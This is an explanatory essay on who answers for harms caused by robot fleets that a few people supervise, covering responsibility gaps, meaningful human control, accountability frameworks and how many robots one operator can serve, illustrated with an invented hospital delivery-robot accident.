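# Human responsibility for robots that few people supervise

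## Robots, their supervisors and the meanings of responsibility

Many robots work without anyone steering them, but people still supervise most of them. Delivery robots travel hospital corridors and driverless taxis carry passengers while a person nearby or in a distant control room monitors them or waits for a request for help. One person may now supervise a dozen or more robots. Someone injured by a robot may therefore seek an answer from the supervisor, the organisation that put the robot to work, or the company that built it.

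English uses the word "responsible" for several different relations, which makes the search harder. A nurse is responsible for a ward, ice is responsible for a fall, and a driver may be responsible for a death in the eyes of the bereaved, a court or both. When a driver with both hands on the wheel harms someone, the driver usually had the duty to prevent the harm, caused it and is to blame for it. The further a person is from the machine, the more likely it is that only some of these are true of them.

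### How supervision thins

The closest form of supervision is direct control, in which one person steers one robot. Engineers call this teleoperation when the two are in different places. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that work over networks, describes a range from direct teleoperation to high-level supervision. Even direct teleoperation is partly automated in recent systems, where a person guides the robot's movements while onboard software keeps it balanced.

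Even a person who supervises only one robot has given up most direct control of it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes this as supervisory control, in which the human sets high-level goals, monitors the system and intervenes only if necessary. Because the robot carries on if the supervisor does nothing, whatever the supervisor later has to explain is likely to be a failure to intervene when they could have.

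*Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) gives a practical reason for supervising several robots instead of controlling them directly. Someone who directly controls several robot arms has to attend to them one after another, which is slow. *HELP* (2026), on training robots under human supervision, describes a set-up in which two people supervise twelve robots. One walks the floor, resets and watches the robots, and presses a key on a portable keyboard when one needs a human takeover. The other sits elsewhere and only manipulates the robots remotely. This division saves each person from constantly switching between tasks, but attention is still scarce. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites findings by Wong and Seet that supervising more robots increases workload and can reduce situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around the machines.

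A robot has the least supervision when a person gets involved only at its request. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis, compares its human agents to a friend whom a quiz show contestant can phone. The vehicle contacts an agent for information about an unusual situation, keeps using its own data while it waits, and stays in control throughout. In a letter that the news site Futurism quoted, the company added that the driving system may use or reject the advice. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles. These are the company's own claims, and outsiders cannot easily check how much the vehicles rely on people. US Senator Markey's office investigated remote assistance at seven companies, and all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need it.

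Whether a supervisor watches the robots or waits for them to ask for help matters a good deal. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) separates interventions that the human starts from help requests that the robot starts, and concludes that remote supervision needs both. A supervisor who only waits for requests will not learn of faults that the robot's software misses, which someone watching may spot. Some systems try to rank the robots for the supervisor. One method, Fleet-DAgger, directs the supervisor's limited attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. However, *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* notes that this method assumes the supervisor can switch between robots immediately and does not account for network delays.

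Real arrangements sometimes move between steps. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its remote staff can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, so the same employee may switch from adviser to driver. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists a relevant design requirement, that the system shall indicate whether a human or the machine is expected to perform a particular operation at a given time. Without this signal, an operator may be unable to tell that they have a duty to act.

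### Operator, deployer and maker

The operator is the person who supervises robots at work or answers their requests for help. The deployer is the organisation that puts the robots to use and employs the operator. The maker designs, builds or updates the robot or its software. For example, Parkview Regional Medical Center in Fort Wayne, Indiana, is the deployer of eleven delivery robots called TUGs, and ST Engineering Aethon is their maker. Parkview (2024) counted 41,510 deliveries by its robots in 2023.

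One organisation can have more than one of these roles. Yardi's *Medical Robots*, a vendor's blog post about the same type of robot, describes a team in Pittsburgh that monitors all TUGs day and night and responds to their alerts. Under that arrangement, the person who responds to a hospital robot's alert does not work for the hospital. Waymo develops its driving software and runs the fleet. Who employs the operator matters because the employer usually decides how many robots each operator serves, what training they get and what else the job includes.

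A hypothetical hospital has a simpler arrangement. It has bought twelve robots to deliver linen, meals and supplies from a maker that still sends software updates, and it employs one operator per shift to serve all twelve. Each robot works for 28 minutes on average before it signals for help, perhaps because a trolley blocks a corridor or a lift door will not open, and the operator takes two minutes to resolve each request.

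### Four senses of being responsible

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) analyse the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an individual, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence such as a collision. They mark a machine's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk to distinguish them from a person's. They argue that a machine can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons and a machine cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. A deployer therefore cannot close a complaint by saying that the robot was responsible.

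Between the actor and the occurrence, Porter and colleagues distinguish four relations, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a person's position. In the invented hospital, the operator has a duty to answer requests and the managers have a duty to choose safe routes. Some duties come from law. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, cite Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. An assigned duty can still be unreasonable. Porter and colleagues propose that a reasonable duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly,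 for example, is not achievable.

Causal responsibility is the difference a person's conduct made to an outcome. Porter and colleagues use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") to decide whether conduct was a cause at all. Suppose a robot hits a glass door because it was moving, its sensor doesn't detect glass, and someone had shut the door. These three conditions are sufficient for the collision together, but not if any one is removed, so each is a cause, and none has to be the main one.

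Douer and Meyer try to quantify responsibility, and they explain why an operator can have a large role but make only a small causal contribution. The operator may lack the authority to take the necessary action, or the automation may be so opaque that formal authority is of little use. Chance may also dominate, so that even an operator who can override every decision hardly changes the odds of a bad outcome. They warn that the law may still treat the operator as fully responsible in all these cases.

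Moral responsibility requires more than causation. Porter and colleagues hold that an outcome is morally attributable to a person only if the person was a cause of it, could practically have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. They apply these conditions to a fictitious collision at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless ship is heading for another vessel, but the radio link fails before the operator can send a command. The missing command is among the causes of the deaths that follow, but it is not morally attributable to the operator, who could not have sent it. If the operator could have warned the other crew but did not, that would be a separate and possibly blameworthy omission.

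A person or organisation that is legally responsible, or liable, may be punished or ordered to pay compensation. Crimes generally require both prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm of a kind within the duty's scope. An organisation can also be liable when it did nothing wrong itself. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same four senses to safety-critical systems, notes that an actor can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as an employer may be for an employee's negligence.

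Causation is thus normally necessary for blame and for liability, though vicarious liability is the awkward case. Neither causing harm nor holding a role is ever enough for blame. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, the preprint of the same work, object to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which would always attribute responsibility and liability to people according to their role in a system's life cycle. They argue that harm can occur without any of the role-holders having done something wrong.

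### A bruised foot

In the invented hospital, a robot carrying linen passes a patient in a wheelchair, fails to detect the low footrest and bruises her foot. It does not request help, because its software has registered no obstacle. The operator is busy with another robot, which is stuck at a lift, and can see only that robot's camera picture. Two weeks earlier, the maker had warned the hospital's logistics manager that its latest update made the sensors less reliable near the floor, and had advised keeping the robots out of corridors with wheelchairs. The manager read the warning but did not change the routes, because a detour would have delayed the linen.

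The operator is the most obvious person responsible by role, because the job description includes the duty to "ensure the safe running of the fleet", though Porter and colleagues' criteria of clarity and achievability both cast doubt on whether one person can do that for twelve robots. Causally, the maker's update and the manager's decision both made a difference, but nothing in the operator's conduct did. The manager is most plainly to blame, having known of the danger and been able to change the routes, but put punctual linen deliveries ahead of patients' safety. The engineers who released the update also have something to explain, though they did give warning. If the patient wants compensation, she will probably claim against the hospital, which as employer may be liable for its manager's negligence.

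### Accountability

This leaves open who has to explain the accident, and to whom. Porter and colleagues mostly imply their answer to the second question, which is that people owe a duty of care to those their conduct affects, here the patient. But the patient may never get to question anyone. The standard definition of accountability comes from public administration. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which set out to examine the institutions of the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

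Each part does some work. If the hospital's safety committee requires a written account from the operator, questions it and can order retraining or a change of duties, the operator is accountable to the committee. That holds even if the committee ends by clearing the operator entirely, because Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He also counts rewards among them. Accountability is therefore wider than blame, and a person can fairly owe an explanation for an event that was not their fault. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for deserved blame, which is a narrower thing.)

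Openness alone does not meet the definition of accountability. A maker that publishes its robots' error logs has informed the public, but nobody in particular can question it or act on the answers. The definition was also not met when the seven companies refused to answer Senator Markey's office, because the office could ask questions and publish its criticism but the companies did not have to reply. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue of a person or organisation from accountability as a mechanism by which a forum calls an actor to account. Here the term means the mechanism, which alone lets an operator know in advance who may demand an explanation.

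The forum can be someone other than the operator's boss. Bovens lists courts, auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, elected representatives, and interest groups or clients, and observes that they apply different standards to the same conduct. A court would ask whether the hospital breached a duty, while a safety inspector might care more about why the warning went no further than one desk.

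Forums also face the opposite difficulty when so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider struggles to tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the whole organisation as the actor, start with its head, pick any member to answer for everyone, or judge each person on their own contribution. If it judges the organisation, it doesn't have to trace individuals. Judging each contribution requires the most evidence, but Bovens considers it morally better once sanctions are at stake. In the hospital, the forum would then judge the manager and the operator separately.

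An accountability gap is a harm for which no forum can fairly and effectively make anyone answer, whether morally, legally or within an organisation. It differs from a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which no person meets the conditions of moral blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would create responsibility gaps. Either gap can occur without the other. A hospital may explain its actions and pay for an accident that was nobody's fault, while a manager who deserves blame may escape it because no record survives of the warning they received.

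## Deciding why a person should answer for what a robot did

A hospital manager who ignored a warning about a robot is easy to blame when it injures a patient. But suppose nobody had been warned, and the robot ran over a patient's foot because it had taught itself a quicker route through a corridor. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone should answer for an injury like that, and for what reason. The reason a deployer chooses for holding someone responsible also determines what it can fairly ask of its operator.

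### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that a person can justly be held responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had suitable alternatives to choose from. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do in normal use. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but the maker is responsible if the machine behaves differently from what the manual describes. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If it burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is.

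A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement, because nobody can write its manual in advance. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. The maker cannot remove these errors without stopping the learning. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum, yet not foresee that the lift will one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour.

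Matthias argues that human supervision, the obvious remedy, is often impossible because the machine has better information than the supervisor, handles too many variables too fast, or would cost too much to watch. One of his cases is a program that looks for lung cancer in places that have no pathologist. If a pathologist were there to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Likewise, a hospital that employed one person to watch each delivery robot could have that person make the deliveries instead.

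He concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to deserve blame for what they do. He also thinks society will not give the machines up, so it has to find a way to deal with harms that it cannot justly blame on anyone.

The argument sets a higher standard of foresight than blame normally requires. Matthias accepts that a maker may know that 97% of its lifts run close to their best performance, but he dismisses this in a footnote because a statistic can't rule out a particular error. Yet people often deserve blame for taking risks whose outcome they couldn't predict. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend can deserve blame for a crash without having known that a car was coming. Similarly, someone who sends out robots knowing that one trip in a thousand ends in a collision has to justify sending them out, even though they can't predict which trip it will be.

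The premise about learning also applies to fewer robots than it seems to. The invented hospital's robots change when the maker sends an update, and a maker that tests its updates first keeps much of the control that Matthias thinks is lost. A robot that keeps learning while it works in the corridors is a harder case. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, point out that certifiers usually examine one machine of a type and assume that the thousandth will behave like the first. Twelve robots that learned separately would come to behave differently, and the operator would have to know each of them. The paper divides the loss of control into a causal part, over what the system does, and an epistemic part, over how it comes to do it. It adds that ignorance does not always excuse a person, who may be to blame for taking too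 little care to find out.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons, considering each candidate for blame in turn. The programmer cannot control what the weapon learns and may have warned the army about it. The commanding officer orders the attack but does not choose the target. The weapon chooses the target, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, but his conclusion depends heavily on a premise from the ethics of war, that armies fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths. No comparable principle allows a hospital to deliver linen by robot only if someone would be to blame for every bruise the robot caused.

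### More than blame can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described one of at least four responsibility gaps. They also think that a large and complicated enough network of people, companies and software can produce a gap even if the system doesn't learn.

The culpability gap is the responsibility gap that Matthias described. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other because they act through systems they don't understand. For example, an operator who releases a waiting robot because of a recommendation on the screen may be unable to tell a patient why that was safe. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a contractor runs the software and keeps its workings secret. An active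 responsibility gap exists when the people who design, run or use a system don't know they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A logistics manager who files sensor warnings under "IT" is an example.

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Better logs might let the operator explain an accident and still leave nobody to blame for it, and a law might make the hospital pay without helping the manager read warnings properly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to expect a single technical or legal fix to deal with all four gaps. They argue that the culpability gap is a particular worry because people who can reliably escape blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People will still want to blame somebody and may pick a scapegoat, who in a robot fleet is likely to be the nearest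 operator (the "moral crumple zone").

### Whether a harm without a culprit is a problem

Some philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap, as Daniel Tigard does in his 2021 article *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. There is at least a strong case that the problem is not new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that bureaucracies and companies had a problem of many hands long before machines could learn. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely steered vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. In his example, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. *Responsibility gaps and technology*, which asks whether the debate is really new, traces the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced machines.

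However, an old problem can still be a large one. Society can absorb the occasional loss of a Mars vehicle, but Matthias claims that such cases are becoming more numerous, and pointing out that some already existed does not answer that claim.

Peter Königs takes the milder view that autonomous robots do open responsibility gaps, but that these need not trouble anyone. The best defence of this view is to ask what the patient still lacks if she has received compensation, an honest explanation and an assurance that the maker has repaired the robots. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mostly a point about the word "gap", and Königs could drop the word and keep his claim. A better reply is that some person or organisation has to owe the compensation,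 explanation and repairs, and have a reason to deliver them. Königs is therefore right only where that has been arranged in advance.

John Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. In a tragic choice, where every option wrongs somebody, whoever decides carries a moral burden, and handing the choice to a machine can spare them that burden. An operator with two robots stuck at once, both carrying urgent medicines, might be grateful for software that decided which to free first. But somebody still has to decide to hand the choice over and what rule the software will follow. Danaher's argument also doesn't apply to the bruised foot, because a detour would only have made the linen late.

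### Who chose the risk, and who will take it on

In 2023, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp proposed speaking of control gaps and aiming for machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable, instead of looking for someone to blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) adopt this proposal in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly splits the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". With this approach, a deployer can look for lost control before anyone is hurt. But machines with an acceptable level of risk will still sometimes injure people, and an injured person will want someone to answer for it.

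But someone chose to run the risk. Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that military commanders can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does because they are in command of it. Matthias comes close to conceding the point in his footnotes, where he writes that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. He treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift did on the day, though the difference may matter little to the person stuck on the 34th floor.

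A decision to take a risk is a stronger reason to demand an explanation and compensation than to blame someone, and the difference is larger when the decision was a good one. Imagine that a hospital's robots injure fewer people than porters with trolleys did, that the hospital checked this and told its patients, and that a robot then hurts someone in a way nobody had thought of. The hospital took a reasonable risk, so it would be odd to blame it, but much less odd to expect it to explain itself and compensate the injured person. Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, suggest that the dispute about responsibility gaps is partly a dispute about what "responsibility" means. This case supports their view, since people who disagree about whether the hospital is responsible may agree on everything it should do next.

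Another group of writers proposes that people take responsibility without being at fault. Nyholm, Lang and a co-author, writing about opaque AI in health care, want the relevant parties to voluntarily accept some moral responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. Trystan Goetze uses the term "moral entanglement" for a vicarious responsibility of this kind. Such behaviour is familiar and decent, as when a surgeon apologises for a complication that no skill could have prevented. Its weakness as a policy for robot fleets is that volunteers can decline, and the people least able to decline are employees. An operator whose boss invites them to "take ownership" of an accident isn't really volunteering. Kiener's version, discussed below, avoids this problem because it rests on duties that a person had before the accident.

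### Meaningful human control

If the problem is lost control, it helps to know how much control is enough. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", neither of which requires a person to operate the robot directly.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and be suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for it.

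If the invented hospital began to rank patient safety above punctual linen, and the robots then took other corridors or slowed down near wheelchairs, their behaviour would track that reason. Their behaviour at the time of the accident did not. The robots would have stopped for a trolley, so they responded well enough to what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to the action. They did not respond to distal reasons, which are the wider plans, values and commitments that the deliveries are supposed to serve.

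However, the robots perfectly tracked one of the manager's reasons, which was to have linen delivered on time. Baum and colleagues report Veluwenkamp's argument that the reasons that count are the ones a person ought to act on, regardless of what actually motivates them. He also saw a problem with this, because a reason that applies to everyone, such as not hurting patients, doesn't single out anyone as responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that such reasons reach people through their roles. Everyone has a reason to avoid hurting the patient's foot, but it is the logistics manager's job to plan the robots' routes around her.

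Whether tracing leads to the operator depends on the robot. A checklist in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running software agents, also works well for robots. Under it, a person can fairly be held responsible for an action if they had the authority to stop it, access to the relevant information, the tools to change it and the time to intervene. The operator had all four for the robot at the lift. For the robot that hit the patient, the operator lacked the information and so had no reason to look at it, which made the authority to stop it of little use.

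Tracking failed, but tracing succeeds through the manager, who had read the maker's warning. The fleet was not under meaningful human control that morning, yet someone was still to blame, so losing such control does not always leave a responsibility gap. A deployer could easily satisfy tracing on paper by naming the operator as the responsible human. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that leaving the label with one person and the control with another "preserves the gap by design".

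With larger fleets, people have to control each machine less directly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people working with drone swarms in emergencies, recommends human control over the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the morally important classifications, "rather than over every drone movement". In the hospital, this would mean control over which corridors are closed and what counts as an obstacle. An operator who answers requests for help usually decides neither. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that tracing has to account for several people at once, and for simple components with no intelligence of their own, such as a lift door, that contribute to an outcome.

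Researchers have not settled how to measure the two conditions. Some have interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driving features about them, while *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with records of how drivers behave in partly automated cars. The second approach seems more promising for operators, because a person can mistakenly feel in control of a fleet.

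### A theorem that some responsibility has no bearer

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, claim to prove what Matthias only argued. They represent people and AI agents as members of a network, with an arrow wherever the output of one influences another. A scheme of accountability gives each member, human or machine, a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. To be legitimate, a scheme has to satisfy four axioms:

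1. Attributability: a member has a share only if their action had a causal effect on the outcome.
2. Foreseeability bound: a member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome given what they did and knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

By the theorem, no scheme satisfies all four if the network contains a loop of influence with at least one person and one machine in it, and the machines in such loops are autonomous enough. A machine's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the proportion of the machine's actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve, and epistemic autonomy is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The autonomy of the whole network is that of its least autonomous machine.

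Suppose an operator and a robot form a loop of two, and the robot's autonomy is 0.7. According to a lemma in the paper, neither can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 0.3, so neither can have a share above 0.3. Their shares add up to at most 0.6. If nobody outside the loop affected the outcome, the remaining 0.4 belongs to no one, which breaks the fourth axiom. In general, the shares in a loop of *n* members with autonomy *a* add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which falls below 1 once *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold, called the "accountability horizon", is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten. According to the paper, a legitimate scheme always exists when there is no loop, for instance where officials review a program's drafts and nothing flows back to it. The paper also makes three technical assumptions: that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned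 policy and its own, that members can foresee an outcome to some degree exactly when they affect it, and that the loop settles into a single stable state.

A fleet with one operator clearly meets the condition about loops, because a robot's request influences the operator and the operator's reply influences the robot. Every robot that can ask for help therefore forms a loop of two with the operator, and the threshold is 0.5. The fleet probably doesn't meet the condition about autonomy. If the operator would approve 95% of what a delivery robot does, its executive autonomy is 0.05, so the product can't exceed 0.05. A robot above the threshold would have to spend more than half its time doing things the operator would reject, and the hospital would stop using it. This second conclusion is less certain, because Tibebu and Shemtaga also use executive autonomy as the weight of the machine's own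 policy in the mixture. A robot that plans every trip alone, and plans it well, would score low under the first definition but high under the second.

Even below the threshold, one person in a loop can never have a share of responsibility above 1 − *a*. If a robot's autonomy is 0.3, the operator can carry at most 0.7 and the robot has to carry the rest. Porter, Ryan and colleagues think a machine cannot bear responsibility, and anyone who agrees will count that 0.3 as missing too.

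More seriously, the theorem covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affected. The bruised foot isn't one, because the manager and the maker both affected it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every such loop must produce at least one outcome that no outsider affected, because an outsider's action doesn't change the equations that describe the loop's members. But a manager who sends a robot down a different corridor changes the inputs to those equations, and so changes their outputs.

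The foreseeability bound is harder still to accept. If a manager knows that a damaged robot will hit someone on one trip in a hundred and sends it out anyway, the probability of a collision, given what the manager did and knew, is 0.01. The manager's share of responsibility for a collision can therefore be no more than 1%. With accidents this rare, the shares will usually add up to far less than 1, however little autonomy the machine has, and the same would be true of a drunk driver in an ordinary car. The claim that legitimate schemes exist below the threshold requires the members' probabilities to add up to at least 1. The paper takes this condition from a legal test of causation and does not derive it from its model. Its experiments on 3,000 randomly generated networks can't justify it because, as the paper acknowledges, they test only whether the model is consistent with itself.

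A hospital therefore shouldn't use the threshold to decide whether its accountability arrangements can work. A more useful by-product of the theorem is Tibebu and Shemtaga's observation that an organisation can always make the shares add up by designating one human overseer, but that person's share then no longer depends on whether they caused or could foresee the harm. This fairly describes a job advertisement that makes one operator responsible for "the safe running of the fleet".

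### Duties that exist before the accident

Baum and colleagues, writing in the same year, find an abundance of responsibility, whereas Tibebu and Shemtaga find too little.

A software secretary, for example, might handle dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Checking every message would defeat its purpose, and looking only at totals would miss a good deal. She therefore oversees it beforehand by writing a "normative agenda", which states the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must call a human. After a period of work, she inspects what happened and revises the agenda. For the hospital's robots, an agenda might state that linen should arrive by nine, that certain corridors are closed to robots while patients are moving about, that patients always come before punctuality, and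 that a robot must call the operator if it can't identify something at floor level.

The argument for responsibility has three premises. A role brings with it a duty to guard against the harms that one's activity may cause. The agenda sets out what that role requires. For someone who delegates work to an autonomous system, guarding against harm consists of writing, inspecting and revising the agenda. If these premises hold, nobody needs to search for a responsible person after an accident, because that person already had the duty before it. Baum and colleagues follow the legal philosopher Antony Duff in holding that responsibility for past harm depends on duties that existed before it. They would ask whether the agenda and its upkeep were good enough for the role, and would not require the person to have foreseen the particular mistake.

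The person owes "strict moral answerability", a notion that Kiener developed. It is strict because it holds even if the person did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and that they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that even if the person had no chance to prevent the harm at that moment, they had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type, which is a way of responding to the same reasons. Someone who answers in this sense is not yet to blame. They may justify what they did, admit a fault and offer an excuse, or show that the harm lay outside their role or that the system didn't cause it. If none of this is possible, they can acknowledge the harm and apologise.

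Several people can owe such an answer at once. If a reasonable agenda fails because the software did not carry it out properly, the person who wrote the agenda and the maker are each fully answerable. "Responsibility is not a pie", the authors write. This contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's fourth axiom, which requires shares of responsibility to add up to 1.

Which picture is right depends on whether people are assigning compensation, a duty to explain, or blame. The patient's medical bills come to a definite sum, so whatever the maker pays reduces what the hospital has to pay. But the manager can fully explain to the patient why the corridor stayed open without reducing how much the engineers have to explain about the update. The completeness axiom therefore suits compensation, which Baum and colleagues explicitly leave aside, and their own picture suits the duty to explain. Blame fits neither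 very well, since two people who do something terrible together are not each half as guilty as one person who does it alone.

Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person in charge of one or more systems. They exclude cases where several people or an institution are in charge. A hospital is an institution with several people in charge, so the account must be extended before it applies to one. They also warn that an organisation can write agendas and hold inspections for show, without really controlling anything. Having to answer can also burden people who did nothing wrong. In a workplace where being questioned already feels like an accusation, an operator who has to appear before a committee after every incident may find it hard to tell strict answerability from blame.

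Still, the account helps clarify what the operator is responsible for. Whoever writes the agenda, the manager in the invented hospital, has the most to answer for. The operator has to answer only for how they respond when a robot calls for help or something on the screen gives them a reason to step in.

### Fault, role and risk

A deployer has three possible grounds for making someone answer for what a robot did. It should choose among them before the first accident, when nobody knows whom the choice will hurt.

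Under a fault rule, the operator answers only for falling short of a standard, for example by leaving a request unanswered while reading the news. Fault is the right ground for disciplining anyone because it respects Matthias's conditions of control and knowledge. The operator must take reasonable care, and the deployer must set a standard that a person supervising twelve robots can meet. But a harmed patient gets nothing if everyone was careful. The rule also gives investigators a reason to search the operator's eight-hour shift for a lapse, which they will usually find.

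Role is a broader ground, because an operator who answers by role has to explain what they were doing and why, even if they did nothing wrong. In the case of the bruised foot, the operator can simply say that they were freeing the other robot and that nothing had prompted them to look elsewhere. Answering by role requires the operator to know their duties, keep an honest record and take part in inquiries, which is fair to ask of a paid professional. It becomes unfair if the role is so wide that the operator must explain every decision other people made about the fleet.

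If taking a risk is the reason a person should answer for harm, responsibility falls mostly on those who decided to use the robots, chose the routes and set the number of robots per person, and who gain from the arrangement, rather than on the operator. Strict liability is the legal version of this idea. The operator needs to do little more than report hazards and near misses, so that the people who took the risk know how large it is. The exception is an operator who personally takes a risk, for example by overriding a robot that has stopped and sending it on without looking at the camera.

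The grounds conflict only if the deployer attaches the same consequence to all of them. The deployer would do better to assign the duty to explain by role, sanctions by fault, and costs by who decided to take the risk. In the invented hospital, the operator would then explain what happened during the shift and go back to work, the manager would face the sanction, and the hospital would pay, though it may have a claim against the maker.

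## Deciding how many robots one person can supervise

A deployer that penalizes operators only when they are at fault has to set a standard they can meet. Whether they can meet it depends largely on how many robots the deployer assigns to each of them.

### The most robots one person can serve

Engineers call this upper limit the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away from it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working again. A robot that works for NT minutes and then needs help for IT minutes takes up the fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time. Fan-out is the number of such fractions that fit into the whole:

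fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

In the invented hospital, a robot works for 28 minutes on average and then needs the operator for two minutes. Each robot takes up a fifteenth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 15. While the operator helps one robot, the other 14 can work.

Both quantities are hard to determine. Neglect time depends on what the deployer counts as working acceptably, and a lower standard makes it longer. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. If the hospital halved its robots' speed, the calculated fan-out would nearly double, but the linen would arrive later. Interaction time is hard to measure because the operator spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Goodrich therefore prefer the term interaction effort, which has no unit and is mainly useful for comparing interfaces.

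### Waiting for help

A fan-out of 15 assumes that the robots take turns, each getting stuck just as the operator finishes with the last one. Real robots get stuck at random, so at some moments nobody needs help and at others four robots do. Queueing theory has a standard model for this situation, which also describes a mechanic who looks after a fixed number of machines. Suppose that working times and help times vary randomly (exponentially, in the usual version) around means of 28 and 2 minutes, and that the operator takes requests in the order they arrive. With *N* robots, the probability that none of them needs help at a given moment is

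P₀ = 1 / Σ [*N*!/(*N* − *n*)! × (IT/NT)ⁿ], summed from *n* = 0 to *N*

The operator is busy for the rest of the time, a fraction 1 − P₀, and so completes (1 − P₀)/IT requests a minute. Dividing *N* by this rate gives the average time between one robot's successive requests. Subtracting the time the robot spends working and getting help leaves the time it spends waiting:

average wait = *N* × IT/(1 − P₀) − NT − IT

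For 12 robots, P₀ is 0.275, so the average wait is 24/0.725 − 30, or 3.1 minutes. The same method gives the other figures.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait before help begins | Requests that wait over 5 minutes | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 0.9 min | 5% | 5.4 |
| 12 | 73% | 3.1 min | 24% | 10.2 |
| 15 | 85% | 5.2 min | 41% | 11.9 |

If operators must respond within five minutes, an operator with 12 robots would break the rule on nearly a quarter of requests, even without ever taking a break or losing concentration. At that staffing level, a late response is poor evidence of fault, and the duty fails Porter and colleagues' test that a reasonable duty must be achievable. The hospital also gains little from adding robots. Going from 12 to 15 puts fewer than two more robots to work on average, because more of them are waiting in corridors.

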